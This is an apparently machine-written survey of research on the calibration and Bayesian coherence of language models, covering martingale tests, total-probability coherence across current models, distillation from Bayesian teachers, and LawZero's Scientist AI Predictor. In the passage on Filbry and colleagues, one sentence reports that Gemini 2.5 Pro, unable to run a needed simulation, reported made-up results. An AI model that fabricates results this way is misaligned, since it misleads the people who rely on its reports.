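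The calibrator did best with forecasts from Claude Sonnet 4, where it reduced the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125 and the calibration error from 0.104 to 0.027. Training it on outcomes alone gave a Brier score of 0.128, so the human forecasts added little. The human crowd had a higher calibration error, 0.055, but a far better Brier score, 0.061. The crowd was much better at predicting which events would happen, perhaps partly because people could follow the news while the questions were open.

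Dai and colleagues also found that forecasts with a larger Beta variance had larger errors, whereas the models' stated confidence predicted error poorly. This does not show that the variance measures only lack of knowledge. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast has a larger expected squared error near 50% than near 0 or 100%, and a Beta distribution with a fixed α + β also has a larger variance when its mean is near 50%.

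### Why these methods need known answers

Calibration training resembles PFN training in that the set of training questions acts as the prior.

But RLCR trains a model to state a single number, the probability that a grader will accept its answer, whereas a posterior predictive distribution covers every possible outcome, including outcomes that nobody will ever observe. For HotpotQA, the grader required an exact match with the reference text, so a model that was certain of a fact but unsure of the expected wording should have stated less than 100% confidence. If the answer key repeats a common misconception, the training rewards confidence in that misconception.

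A simulator generates an outcome for every training case, but developers who train on real questions have to use ones that people have already answered or wait for events to resolve them. Neither approach provides answers about what would have happened if a government had chosen a different policy, or what caused an accident that left no evidence. A model's confidence on such questions has to generalize from questions with known answers, and no one can measure how well it generalizes without the missing answers.

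## Whether language models update and combine probabilities as a Bayesian would

Most documents keep to one subject and style, so a network that predicts text well has to infer them from the opening. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) used this observation to explain why language models can learn a task from a few examples in a prompt without explicit training to do so. They propose that the model infers a "latent concept" that the examples share, such as naming capital cities. Its prediction is then a posterior predictive distribution, with concepts as the hypotheses.

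Researchers can test this hypothesis in three ways when the examples are independent draws from one task. Shuffling the examples should not change the model's prediction. Adding examples that the model generated itself should not change the prediction on average, which is the martingale condition. Uncertainty about the task should shrink at a known rate as real examples accumulate. Xie and colleagues trained transformers and recurrent networks on synthetic documents, and both learned from examples in the input. But the order of the examples affected the results, so the hypothesis held only approximately even on synthetic data.

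### The martingale test

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) starts with a company that has outcomes for 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial and asks a language model to fill in the rest. If the model's average forecast for patient 100 differs from its forecast for patient 51, the outcomes the model made up for the patients in between have changed the forecast without adding any information.

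Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4, all of which are now several generations old. Each model received a list of observations and extended it many times. They checked whether the average outcome stayed constant along the generated sequence, and whether each generated outcome was as closely related to distant outcomes as to the next one. They counted a violation when a result fell outside the 95% interval from an exact Bayesian predictor.

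With 50 observed coin flips and 25 imagined ones, most models passed, but GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. With 100 imagined flips, failures were much more common. On normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main setting, and GPT-3.5 deviated in others. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short text records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. In a separate test, the uncertainty of Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's would as they saw more flips, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen only a few.

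Falck and colleagues note that the failures on long sequences could come from the model occasionally slipping out of the task, rather than from non-Bayesian updating. If a model has a 1% chance of slipping at each step, it slips at least once in 22% of sequences of 25 flips and in 63% of sequences of 100. The failures on shorter sequences are harder to explain this way.

A model that fails the martingale test still has coherent token probabilities, because multiplying them always gives a single joint distribution over sequences. The model violates the assumption that position carries no information. A theorem of Bruno de Finetti says that a predictor treats observations as independent draws from an unknown process exactly when its joint distribution makes every ordering of them equally probable. For example, a forecaster who expects a coin to wear down with use would fail the test and still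 be coherent. Order usually matters in ordinary text, so a model trained on text might reasonably start out expecting it to matter. Its forecasts would still be wrong for the drug trial, where the order of the patients is arbitrary.

### What the order of the examples costs

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that transformers are not exact Bayesian predictors, and ask how much the order of the examples adds to log loss. The identity that splits the error of several PFNs into shared and removable parts applies here, with different orders of the examples in place of different networks. It shows that a noticeable change in the probability can add very little log loss. Suppose the correct probability is 0.8 and the model gives 0.75 for one order and 0.85 for the other. The average of the two predictions is exactly right. Using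 a single order instead adds 0.008 on average to the expected log loss, which is 0.50 for a forecaster who predicts the correct probability.

On simple sequences, the measured excess log loss was also small. After 256 binary symbols, Qwen2.5-7B's log loss exceeded the Bayesian reference's by 0.020 bits per symbol, and the 14-billion-parameter version's exceeded it by 0.011. The researchers first mixed in 1% of a uniform distribution to rule out probabilities of zero. After only four symbols, the average prediction over symbol orders was about 0.13 bits closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the plug-in one. This test is easy to pass, because the plug-in prediction gave one outcome a probability of zero in about half of these cases before the same 1% adjustment. The models were about as close to (r + 1)/(n + 2), which is also a Bayesian forecast, as to the reference.

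The sensitivity to order comes from the transformer's positional encoding. Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers on coin flips with and without it. Without it, shuffling the flips changed the predictions by no more than rounding error. With any of four standard encodings, predictions varied with the order, although even the worst order sampled raised the loss by less than 0.01 bits per flip. Müller and colleagues had left positional encoding out of their PFNs to avoid this sensitivity. A language model needs it to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

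Users can still average predictions over different orders, and *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) also found that this makes predictions more Bayesian. The gain depends on the task. On MMLU questions with eight worked examples, averaging over 16 orders lowered Qwen2.5-7B's log loss only from 0.7235 to 0.7212. When the prompt contained passages of evidence in an arbitrary order, averaging reduced log loss by 0.104 per token for the same model and by 0.010 for Llama 3.1 8B.

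This reply holds for prediction, which is judged by log loss on real observations. It is weaker for separating uncertainty due to lack of knowledge from uncertainty due to chance, because the method for doing that feeds the model long sequences of its own output, and small errors at each step can accumulate.

### Answering the same question again and again

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale test to multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answer the same question many times in a row, with all earlier answers in context. At each step, they recorded the exact probability the model assigned to each option. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. A steady average is necessary for the martingale condition but not sufficient.

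On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Llama was right on 78% of questions when asked once, but its settled answers were right on only 50%. Starting the sequence with five independently sampled answers reduced the drift and restored the accuracy, but the seeded sequence was less well calibrated than a single direct answer, with an expected calibration error of 0.197 compared with 0.107. On a short version of MMLU, seeding lowered the error from 0.246 to 0.128.

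Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the models so that early predictions matched later ones. This reduced the drift further and, with five seed answers, lowered the error on CommonsenseQA to 0.067. But the training compares the model's predictions only with each other, and the researchers state that satisfying the martingale condition does not guarantee calibration.

### Updating on stated evidence

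The martingale test examines a network's implicit updating, but a user can also state the evidence and ask for a new probability. In one diagnostic from *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a model with a strong prior belief received 25 facts for a hypothesis and 25 against. Its answer fell to 0.51, as if it had started with no opinion, whereas formally combining its prior with the evidence gave 0.74. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that, across five model families, larger and more capable base models update more consistently.

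Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) show in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that written reasoning can bring language models much closer to the exact Bayesian posterior. In their main test, a model must identify which of eight invented protein classes a sample belongs to. The prompt gives the prior, the probability of every measurement under each class, and the results so far. Without reasoning, all five open models strayed far from the exact posterior after a few measurements. By the end, they gave the true class over 30 percentage points less probability, on average, than a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, three of these models came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the program.

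A harder version has no formula for the likelihood. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, and reported made-up results. Given a Python environment, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct posterior.

In these successes, the model calculates from numbers in the prompt, so they do not support Xie and colleagues' hypothesis about what a network does in a single pass. They suggest that a model can work out a Bayesian update in writing even when its immediate output is not one. The immediate output also matters in practice, because models produce much of their output without a written calculation.

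Filbry and colleagues also tested coherence with forecasting questions. If a model gives two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and one of them must happen, a bookmaker can sell it a bet on each for a total of $1.10 and pay out exactly $1. This guaranteed loss is called a Dutch book. When the researchers asked related questions in separate chats, they could construct a Dutch book in over half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A model that can see its earlier answers can make later ones consistent with them, so only the separate chats test whether its answers agree without that help.

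### The law of total probability

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, uses separate calls throughout. The test concerns a hidden variable z, such as whether a news source is careful. The law of total probability requires that

P(X) = Σ_z P(z) P(X | z)

Potash asks a model for P(X) directly, for the probability of each state of z, and for the probability of X given each state. The model does not see its other answers in any call, and the prompt never gives the value of z, so the model has to infer it from records.

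| Family | Records in the prompt | Hidden variable |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Reports from one to three sources, with their track records | Whether one source is careful or careless |
| Diagnostic | An inspection log for a faulty machine | Which of three faults is present |
| Causal | A table of counts for treatments and outcomes | A factor that affects both |
| HoVer | Reports on the parts of a compound claim, with invented names | Whether a linking part is true, or whether a source is careful |

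The HoVer items adapt an existing set of claims that take several steps to verify. All families except the causal one come in two versions, one that states every probability and one that uses only words such as "usually". The causal items ask what would happen if someone imposed a treatment, which requires averaging over the hidden factor in the same way. Potash can compute the correct answer to every question from the numbers used to generate the item.

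In one source item, two sources report that a textile plant will not close this year, and a third reports that it will. Before any reports, such claims are true 30% of the time. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. Given the records, one of the doubters, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful with probability 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so

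P(closes) = 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Suppose a model puts the chance that the Gazette is careful at 0.25 and the two conditional probabilities at 0.10 and 0.40. These answers imply 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.325. If the model directly answers 0.40, the two routes disagree. Potash measures the gap in log-odds, where logit p = log[p / (1 − p)]:

r = logit 0.40 − logit 0.325 = −0.41 − (−0.73) ≈ 0.33

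The residual r is zero for a coherent model. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 corresponds to about 2.5 percentage points. Before the calculation, Potash clips all probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

A residual can also arise because answers vary with the wording, so Potash asked some items in three wordings. If an item's residuals are 0.3, 0 and −0.3, averaging over wordings removes the error, but not if they are 0.3 each time. To estimate the part of the residual that persists across wordings, Potash squared each item's average residual, took the mean of these squares over many items, subtracted a third of the variance between wordings, and took the square root. The subtraction is needed because an average of three answers still contains a third of that variance.

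### Seven current models

Potash ran the test on seven models in October 2026. The first column of results gives the average size of the residual over 90 items, and the last gives the rank correlation between the size of the residual and the error of the direct answer.

| Model | Mean residual | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Rewording noise | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 | 0.62 |
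| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 | 0.40 |

GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from its own averages by a mean of 1.5 percentage points, Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9 and Claude Haiku 5.5's by 6.1. The difference between the top two models is not statistically significant. GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual, but GLM's comes mostly from unstable answers and Gemini's is more persistent. DeepSeek was almost exact on most items and consistently wrong on a few. Its persistent residual is larger than its mean residual because the persistent residual weights large errors more heavily.

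The persistent errors mostly differed from item to item, so no fixed correction would remove them. Where a model had a consistent bias, its direction depended on the model. Haiku's direct answers tended to be too high relative to its averages, and Gemini's too low.

The models did well on items that required only calculation. On source and diagnostic items that stated every number, no model's mean residual exceeded 0.055. On HoVer items described only in words, the mean residual reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. All but two of the causal answers were also coherent. Both exceptions came from the same item, where DeepSeek and GLM gave the observed rate at which batteries charged a certain way kept their capacity, instead of the rate expected if every battery were charged that way.

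In every model, direct answers with large residuals tended to be less accurate. Those with a residual above 0.5 had 2.2 to 4.8 times the error of those with a residual of at most 0.1, although GPT-6.1 Sol had only two answers above 0.5 and Opus had four. This is partly arithmetic, since two estimates that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. A large residual is still a useful warning because it can be calculated without knowing the correct answer, but it does not show which estimate to trust. When the answers were badly incoherent, the average over the hidden variable was more accurate than the direct answer in 64% of cases for Gemini and 28% for Haiku.

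Longer reasoning did not make the answers more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus used about 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while DeepSeek used 16,900. Across different wordings of the same question, the length of a model's reasoning had no detectable relation to its residual. This is compatible with Filbry and colleagues' result, which compares reasoning with no reasoning.

The study is a preprint by a single author. It compares the models on 95 shared items, but its estimates of persistent incoherence come from only 57 and have wide intervals. Grok ran at low reasoning effort, GLM and DeepSeek at high, and the others at medium. The ranking of the models in the middle of the table could easily change.

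Measured incoherence also depends on how researchers read a model's probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) checked whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1. For Qwen3.8-27B, the violation was 0.293 when read from the first token's probability and 0.122 when the model wrote its probability out. For Jev, a model that outputs probabilities directly, it was 0.064.

### Coherent but wrong, calibrated but inconsistent

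A coherent model can be badly calibrated. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.9 to a source being careful, 0.95 to a careful source being right, and 0.55 to a careless source being right. It then gives a typical report a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.91, so its residual is zero. If the two accuracy rates are correct but only 30% of sources are careful, 67% of the reports are true, and the model is heavily overconfident.

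A calibrated model can also be incoherent. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town, and a model always outputs 0.3 for the probability of rain, whatever the barometer reads. When asked for the probability that the day will be dry, the model uses the barometer and assigns 0.9 on half the days and 0.5 on the other half. If 90% and 50% of those days, respectively, turn out dry, both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated, yet the two probabilities sum to 1.2 on half the days and 0.8 on the rest. The inconsistency shows that the model does not use all the information it has when it forecasts rain.

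### The case for posterior training

The Scientist AI proposal trains its Predictor with an objective that penalises inconsistent probabilities for hidden explanations. According to Potash, its designers chose to average over explanations partly because they expected direct predictions to be "potentially incoherent". GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus come within two percentage points of coherence without that objective. So incoherence is a weaker argument for posterior training than it seemed when Falck and colleagues published their results, at least for the strongest models and for questions whose evidence fits in a prompt.

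Across all seven existing models, averaging over a hidden variable also gave an answer closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases. Averaging can help only if the model's probabilities for the hidden states are good, and these were often the least accurate part of the calculation.

The results suggest that posterior training could help more with verbal, multi-step claims, where several models had large inconsistencies. Even there, penalizing inconsistency would not be enough, because a model could avoid the penalty by holding coherent but wrong beliefs about sources, as in the example above. The stronger case for posterior training depends on whether it gives hidden causes the right probabilities. Potash could check those probabilities because he generated the records himself, but for most real questions nobody knows how many sources are careful.

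## Language models trained on a Bayesian teacher's predictions

When a Bayesian predictor already exists for a task, researchers can train a language model to copy it. This is a form of distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of another predictor, the teacher. *Bayesian Dark Knowledge* (Korattikara Balan, Rathod and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea for Bayesian neural networks, with one ordinary network trained to match predictions averaged over many settings of the weights, so that a single pass could replace many.

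A PFN also gives a posterior predictive distribution in one pass, but it is trained on simulated outcomes rather than the correct probabilities. Distillation needs a teacher that can compute those probabilities, at least approximately. For language models, the teacher has been either another language model with a distribution over some of its weights or a program that does exact Bayesian inference on a small task.

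### A distribution over adapter weights

Averaging over all the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters is impractical. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves far fewer weights to average over. It keeps each pretrained weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, which together form an adapter:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so the adapter contains 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

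Ordinary fine-tuning by maximum likelihood finds a single value for each number in the adapter. BLoB, a method that Wang, Shi and colleagues published in 2024, learns a Gaussian distribution over adapter weights instead. To make a prediction, a program draws N sets of weights θₙ from this distribution and averages their outputs:

p(y | x) ≈ (1/N) Σₙ p(y | x, θₙ)

This average is only a rough posterior predictive distribution. The Gaussian approximates the true posterior over the adapter, and the method ignores uncertainty about the pretrained weights. It is also slow, because every prediction takes N passes through the model.

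### Copying the average

Zhao, Tsang and colleagues (2026), in *Dist2ill*, use a BLoB teacher to train a student with an ordinary rank-8 adapter. The student minimises the KL divergence from the teacher's averaged prediction, over the training questions x:

loss = E[ KL(p_teacher(y | x) ‖ p_student(y | x)) ]

The student's remaining divergence from the teacher on new questions is an amortization error, as with a PFN. A student without this error would still reproduce all of the teacher's errors.

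The procedure has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the teacher on questions with known answers.
2. For each training question, average the teacher's predictions over 100 draws of the adapter weights.
3. Over the student's first 1,000 training steps, move gradually from log loss on the correct answers to the distillation loss.
4. For the remaining 9,000 steps, train the student only on the teacher's probabilities.

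The start is gradual because training directly on the teacher's probabilities could be unstable. For the four smallest datasets, the researchers also doubled the training data by having GPT-4o-mini reword each question and using the teacher's predictions on the new versions.

They tested the method with Llama 3.1 8B on six multiple-choice and yes/no datasets. WinoGrande questions are about what an ambiguous word refers to, ARC and OpenBookQA cover school science, and BoolQ has yes/no questions about a passage. To test the method on shifted data, they trained on OpenBookQA and tested on ARC and on chemistry and physics questions from MMLU. The table leaves out BoolQ, where the student's log loss was 0.24, compared with 0.52 for maximum likelihood. "Mean weights" is the plug-in prediction from the centre of the teacher's distribution.

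| Test | Log loss, maximum likelihood | Log loss, mean weights | Log loss, teacher | Log loss, student | Calibration error, teacher | Calibration error, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.099 | 0.092 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.043 | 0.024 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.20 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.054 | 0.048 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.027 | 0.045 |
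| OpenBookQA | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.029 | 0.026 |
| Shifted: ARC-Challenge | 1.07 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.056 | 0.055 |
| Shifted: ARC-Easy | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.025 | 0.049 |
| Shifted: chemistry | 1.91 | 1.53 | 1.34 | 1.32 | 0.167 | 0.137 |
| Shifted: physics | 2.25 | 1.54 | 1.35 | 1.34 | 0.128 | 0.157 |

On the six datasets used for training, the student's accuracy was within two points of the maximum likelihood model's, so its lower log loss came almost entirely from better probabilities. The maximum likelihood model answered 81% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly. If it had always assigned 81% probability to its chosen answer and split the rest evenly among three other options, its log loss would have been about 0.69. Its actual log loss was 1.20, which is a sign of severe overconfidence.

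The student did better than the teacher's mean weights on all but one of the tests. Both predictions come from the same teacher and take one pass, but only the student learned from averaged predictions, so the comparison isolates the value of averaging. A plain ensemble of separately fine-tuned adapters also averages predictions, but its calibration error on ARC-Challenge was still 0.135, so the quality of the average depends on which weights produce the predictions.

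The student sometimes scores better than its teacher, partly because the teacher's test scores use only 10 draws per question, while the student was trained on averages of 100. The reworded questions also helped. In an earlier version of the paper, students trained without them had a higher calibration error than the teacher on all four of the smaller datasets, for example 0.090 compared with 0.054 on ARC-Challenge. Their log loss on ARC-Challenge was 0.58, still less than half that of maximum likelihood, so most of the improvement came from the teacher's probabilities.

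Zhao and colleagues report that the student had the lowest calibration error and log loss of any one-pass method on all six datasets. Some methods that average at test time did better, and the comparison did not include temperature scaling, which takes much less compute than training a Bayesian teacher.

Distillation greatly improved log loss on shifted data and removed a lot of unjustified confidence, but the student still predicted poorly on chemistry and physics and was noticeably miscalibrated. Its log loss there was only slightly better than the 1.39 that comes from giving each of four options a probability of 25%, while the maximum likelihood model's was much worse. The student's calibration error there was over five times its calibration error on OpenBookQA. On all four shifted tests, its accuracy was two to six points below the maximum likelihood model's.

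### What one probability leaves out

A student trained to match only the teacher's average prediction cannot learn whether the teacher's uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric. Its target is 0.5 both when every set of adapter weights gives 0.5 and when half the sets give 0.99 and half give 0.01.

*Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tries to keep this information by training students to output a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two options. For example, with two options, Beta(100, 100) would fit sets of weights that agree on 0.5, while Beta(0.02, 0.02), which puts nearly all its probability close to 0 or 1, would fit sets that disagree. On text classification, these students were about as accurate as their teachers and gave comparable uncertainty estimates. With one of the teachers, they were also better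 calibrated than students that output a single set of probabilities. The method has not yet been extended to open-ended text.

Zhao and colleagues also extend distillation to written answers. For maths problems, their teacher is the language model itself, with fixed weights, and they average over samples of its reasoning. With one sample, Qwen3-8B's calibration error was 0.44, because a single sampled answer gets 100% confidence. With 100 samples, the error fell to 0.06. The student learns to write several candidate answers in one response, and a small added network assigns them probabilities. Unlike uncertainty distillation, which uses known answers to correct the model's answer frequencies, this method copies them uncorrected. That is risky for models whose frequencies are poorly calibrated, such as Gemma 3 1B, whose error was still 0.25 with 100 samples.

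### Booking flights for simulated users

An exact Bayesian teacher avoids BLoB's approximations, but it requires a task small enough to solve exactly. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, an assistant sees three flights, recommends one, and then learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price.

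A simulated user has a preference θ for each feature of a flight, from −1 (strongly prefers low values) to 1 (strongly prefers high values) in steps of 0.5. The user multiplies each feature's value by the matching preference, adds up the results, and picks the flight with the highest total. There are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users, excluding the one who is indifferent to every feature.

The Bayesian teacher starts by treating all 624 possible users as equally likely. After each choice, it rules out every user who would have chosen differently, then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. It averages the preferences of the remaining users and recommends the flight that scores best on that average.

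The researchers fine-tuned three open models on 10 five-round conversations per user, or 31,200 recommendations. They trained one version of each model to copy the Bayesian teacher's recommendations and another to copy those of an "oracle" that is given the user's preferences and is always right. The table shows the percentage of recommendations that matched the user's choice, with the last two columns measured after the final round. Random guessing would score 33% on flights.

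| Model | Teacher | Flights, after 1 round | Flights, after 5 rounds | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37 | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| | Oracle | 50 | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| | Bayesian | 57 | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 36 | 38 | 41 | 59 |
| | Oracle | 48 | 62 | 56 | 63 |
| | Bayesian | 57 | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37 | 37 | 36 | 43 |
| | Oracle | 43 | 53 | 48 | 66 |
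| | Bayesian | 55 | 68 | 59 | 69 |

The Bayesian teacher reached 58% after one round and 81% after five. Without fine-tuning, the small models learned almost nothing from the user's choices. Llama 3 70B did best among the models that weren't fine-tuned, reaching 58% after five rounds. Human volunteers reached 47%. Asking the models to reason in writing didn't help much, although Filbry and colleagues later found large gains from reasoning in newer models.

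The students also learned more than a fixed rule for flights. A choice between two flights that differ only in price reveals more about the user's price preference than a choice between flights that differ in every way. The original Gemma was no better at using informative choices than uninformative ones, while the version trained on a Bayesian teacher's predictions was clearly sensitive to how informative the choices were.

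The models were not trained on the hotel or web shopping tasks. The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, but the shopping task uses descriptions of real products, and its range of possible preferences is too large for an exact Bayesian program. Models taught by the Bayesian teacher still did better on the shopping task than models taught by the oracle, though for Qwen the difference was only three points.

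### Why guesses can teach more than answers

Surprisingly, language models learn less from the oracle than from the Bayesian teacher, even though the oracle is always right. Part of the general explanation is that soft targets give a probability for each answer, whereas hard labels give only the correct answer.

Suppose the evidence in a type of question supports option B with probability 0.8. A network trained on hard labels would learn that probability from unlimited questions, but when there are few questions, hard labels are much noisier than soft targets. Estimating the probability with a standard error of 0.05 takes 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² = 64 hard labels, while a single soft target from a correct teacher is already 0.8.

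Repeated training on the same questions makes the difference larger. A network that memorises hard labels can bring its training loss close to zero by predicting each one with near-certainty. With a soft target of 0.8, the loss is lowest when the network predicts 0.8, no matter how often the question is repeated. This is probably why the BLoB students avoided the overconfidence of maximum-likelihood training.

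In the flight task, however, the Bayesian teacher also supplies hard labels, since the student's training target is only the recommended flight. The teacher's advantage over the oracle is that, once the user has made one or two choices, its recommendation follows from the student's input, whereas the oracle's depends on hidden preferences. After one round, two users with identical histories may want different flights, so the oracle can give contradictory labels for the same input.

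Oracle teaching is PFN training with simulated users as the tasks, so with enough data the contradictions would average out. A student that learned the posterior predictive distribution and recommended the most probable flight would be at least as accurate as the Bayesian teacher. But 31,200 recommendations are few for this kind of training, since the PFNs that Hülskamp and colleagues tested each trained on 3.2 million simulated tables.

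### Accuracy without calibration

In their main results, Qiu and colleagues report accuracy and agreement with the Bayesian teacher (about 80% for its students), but not log loss or calibration error. There is reason to expect poor calibration, because the training rewards a student for giving the recommended flight a probability close to 1, even when the teacher gives it a much lower one. A student that copied the teacher perfectly would give every recommendation a probability of 1, but after one round only 58% of them would be right, a calibration error of 0.42. Its token probabilities would accurately predict the teacher's recommendation but overstate the chance that the user wants that flight. The oracle always recommends the flight the user wants, so training on its recommendations rewards accurate probabilities for the user's choice. Its students could therefore be better calibrated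 despite being less accurate.

The teacher does not always recommend the flight the user is most likely to choose. Suppose the posterior gives a 60% probability to a mild preference for late departures (0.5) and 40% to a strong preference for early ones (−1). The average preference is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.1. The teacher therefore recommends the earlier of two flights that differ only in departure time, although the user has a 60% chance of choosing the later one. This maximises the user's average satisfaction, but the student does not see the probabilities.

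A teacher designed for calibration would instead give each flight the total posterior probability of the users who would choose it, 0.6 and 0.4 in this example. The program can compute these numbers easily. Qiu and colleagues suggest training on explicit probability distributions as future work.

The students rated a user's preferences on a scale of 1 to 5. The Bayesian teacher's students gave the most accurate ratings, and recommendations computed from the ratings were generally better than those the models gave directly. But a rating is a best guess about a preference and doesn't measure how sure the model is.

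### What the student inherits

The teacher assumes that people never choose against their own preferences, so if someone does so even once, it assigns their true preferences a probability of zero and can never raise it again. In tests with 500 people in place of simulated users, many participants' choices conflicted with the preferences they had stated, and every assistant was much less accurate, including the teacher itself, an exact Bayesian program. The language models trained on its predictions did better than the teacher, perhaps because they had learned its rule only approximately and so did not rule out possibilities completely.

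The teacher's prior was also unrealistic. Among the 624 simulated users, 250 prefer cheap flights and 250 prefer expensive ones. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* calls the assumption that everyone wants the cheapest option a simple heuristic that untrained models fall back on. This heuristic works well with real users but fails with the simulated ones. With real users, the original models did well from the start but did not improve over the rounds, and the models fine-tuned on the Bayesian teacher's predictions beat them only in some model families. Fine-tuning on uniformly distributed users may have weakened a useful prior that the models had absorbed from text. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, teachers with other priors produced similar results, so the fine-tuned models' accuracy may not depend much on the teacher's prior, though their probabilities after one or two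 choices would depend on it more.

The transfer to web shopping shows that a student can still update its predictions in a task where no exact teacher exists, but its probabilities may not stay calibrated there. The BLoB students learned from probabilities, and their calibration error rose from 0.026 on OpenBookQA to 0.137 on chemistry. Models trained with RLCR, which rewards accurate stated confidence, similarly became less calibrated on questions unlike those in their training.

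A wider range of teachers might help. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) draws on probabilistic programs, which describe in code how hidden causes produce data. Someone still has to write each program, including its prior, and the student's knowledge of the causes is limited by the programs and its own pretraining.

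## The Scientist AI Predictor

Existing Bayesian teachers for language models cover either a small adapter's weights or a task small enough to solve exactly. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, wants to train a network towards a posterior over statements about the whole world. Nobody can compute that posterior, so no teacher or simulator can supply the correct probabilities.

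LawZero calls its design the Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes it, without equations, as a world model that generates theories and an inference machine that answers questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio et al., 2026) defines the component that gives probabilities, called the Predictor, and argues that it would be accurate. The paper also proves, under further assumptions, a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor.

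### Statements and causal models

The Predictor takes a statement y and a context x, and returns Q(y | x), its probability that y is true given x. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with an output of 0.05. Every valid statement names a variable that is either true or false, so "Yoshua uttered Hello!" is valid but "Hello!" is not.

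The hypotheses are causal models. A causal model W is a program that lists, for each statement, the other statements that directly affect it, along with a rule that computes its truth from them and from random noise. For example, a model might make wet streets depend on rain, and rain depend on air pressure. The prior P₀ gives every causal model a positive probability and strongly favours shorter programs. Conditioning it on a dataset Dₙ of n records gives the posterior Pₙ. If we treat the models as mutually exclusive, the Predictor's target is the usual average over hypotheses:

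Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ) = Σ_W Pₙ(W | x) P₀(y | x, W, Dₙ)

The last factor includes Dₙ because the records describe the same world as y, so they can still provide information about y once W is fixed. According to *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), if two theories fit the data equally well, the system would average over both and have no drive to run an experiment that might decide between them.

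A PFN learns to handle any dataset its simulator can produce. The Predictor instead approximates the posterior for one fixed dataset, which is meant to include most of the text that current language models train on.

### Recording who said what

Before training, a program converts every source into two kinds of records, a step LawZero calls contextualization. A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something at a certain time and place. Most text becomes communication acts. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, which is a true record of a false claim.

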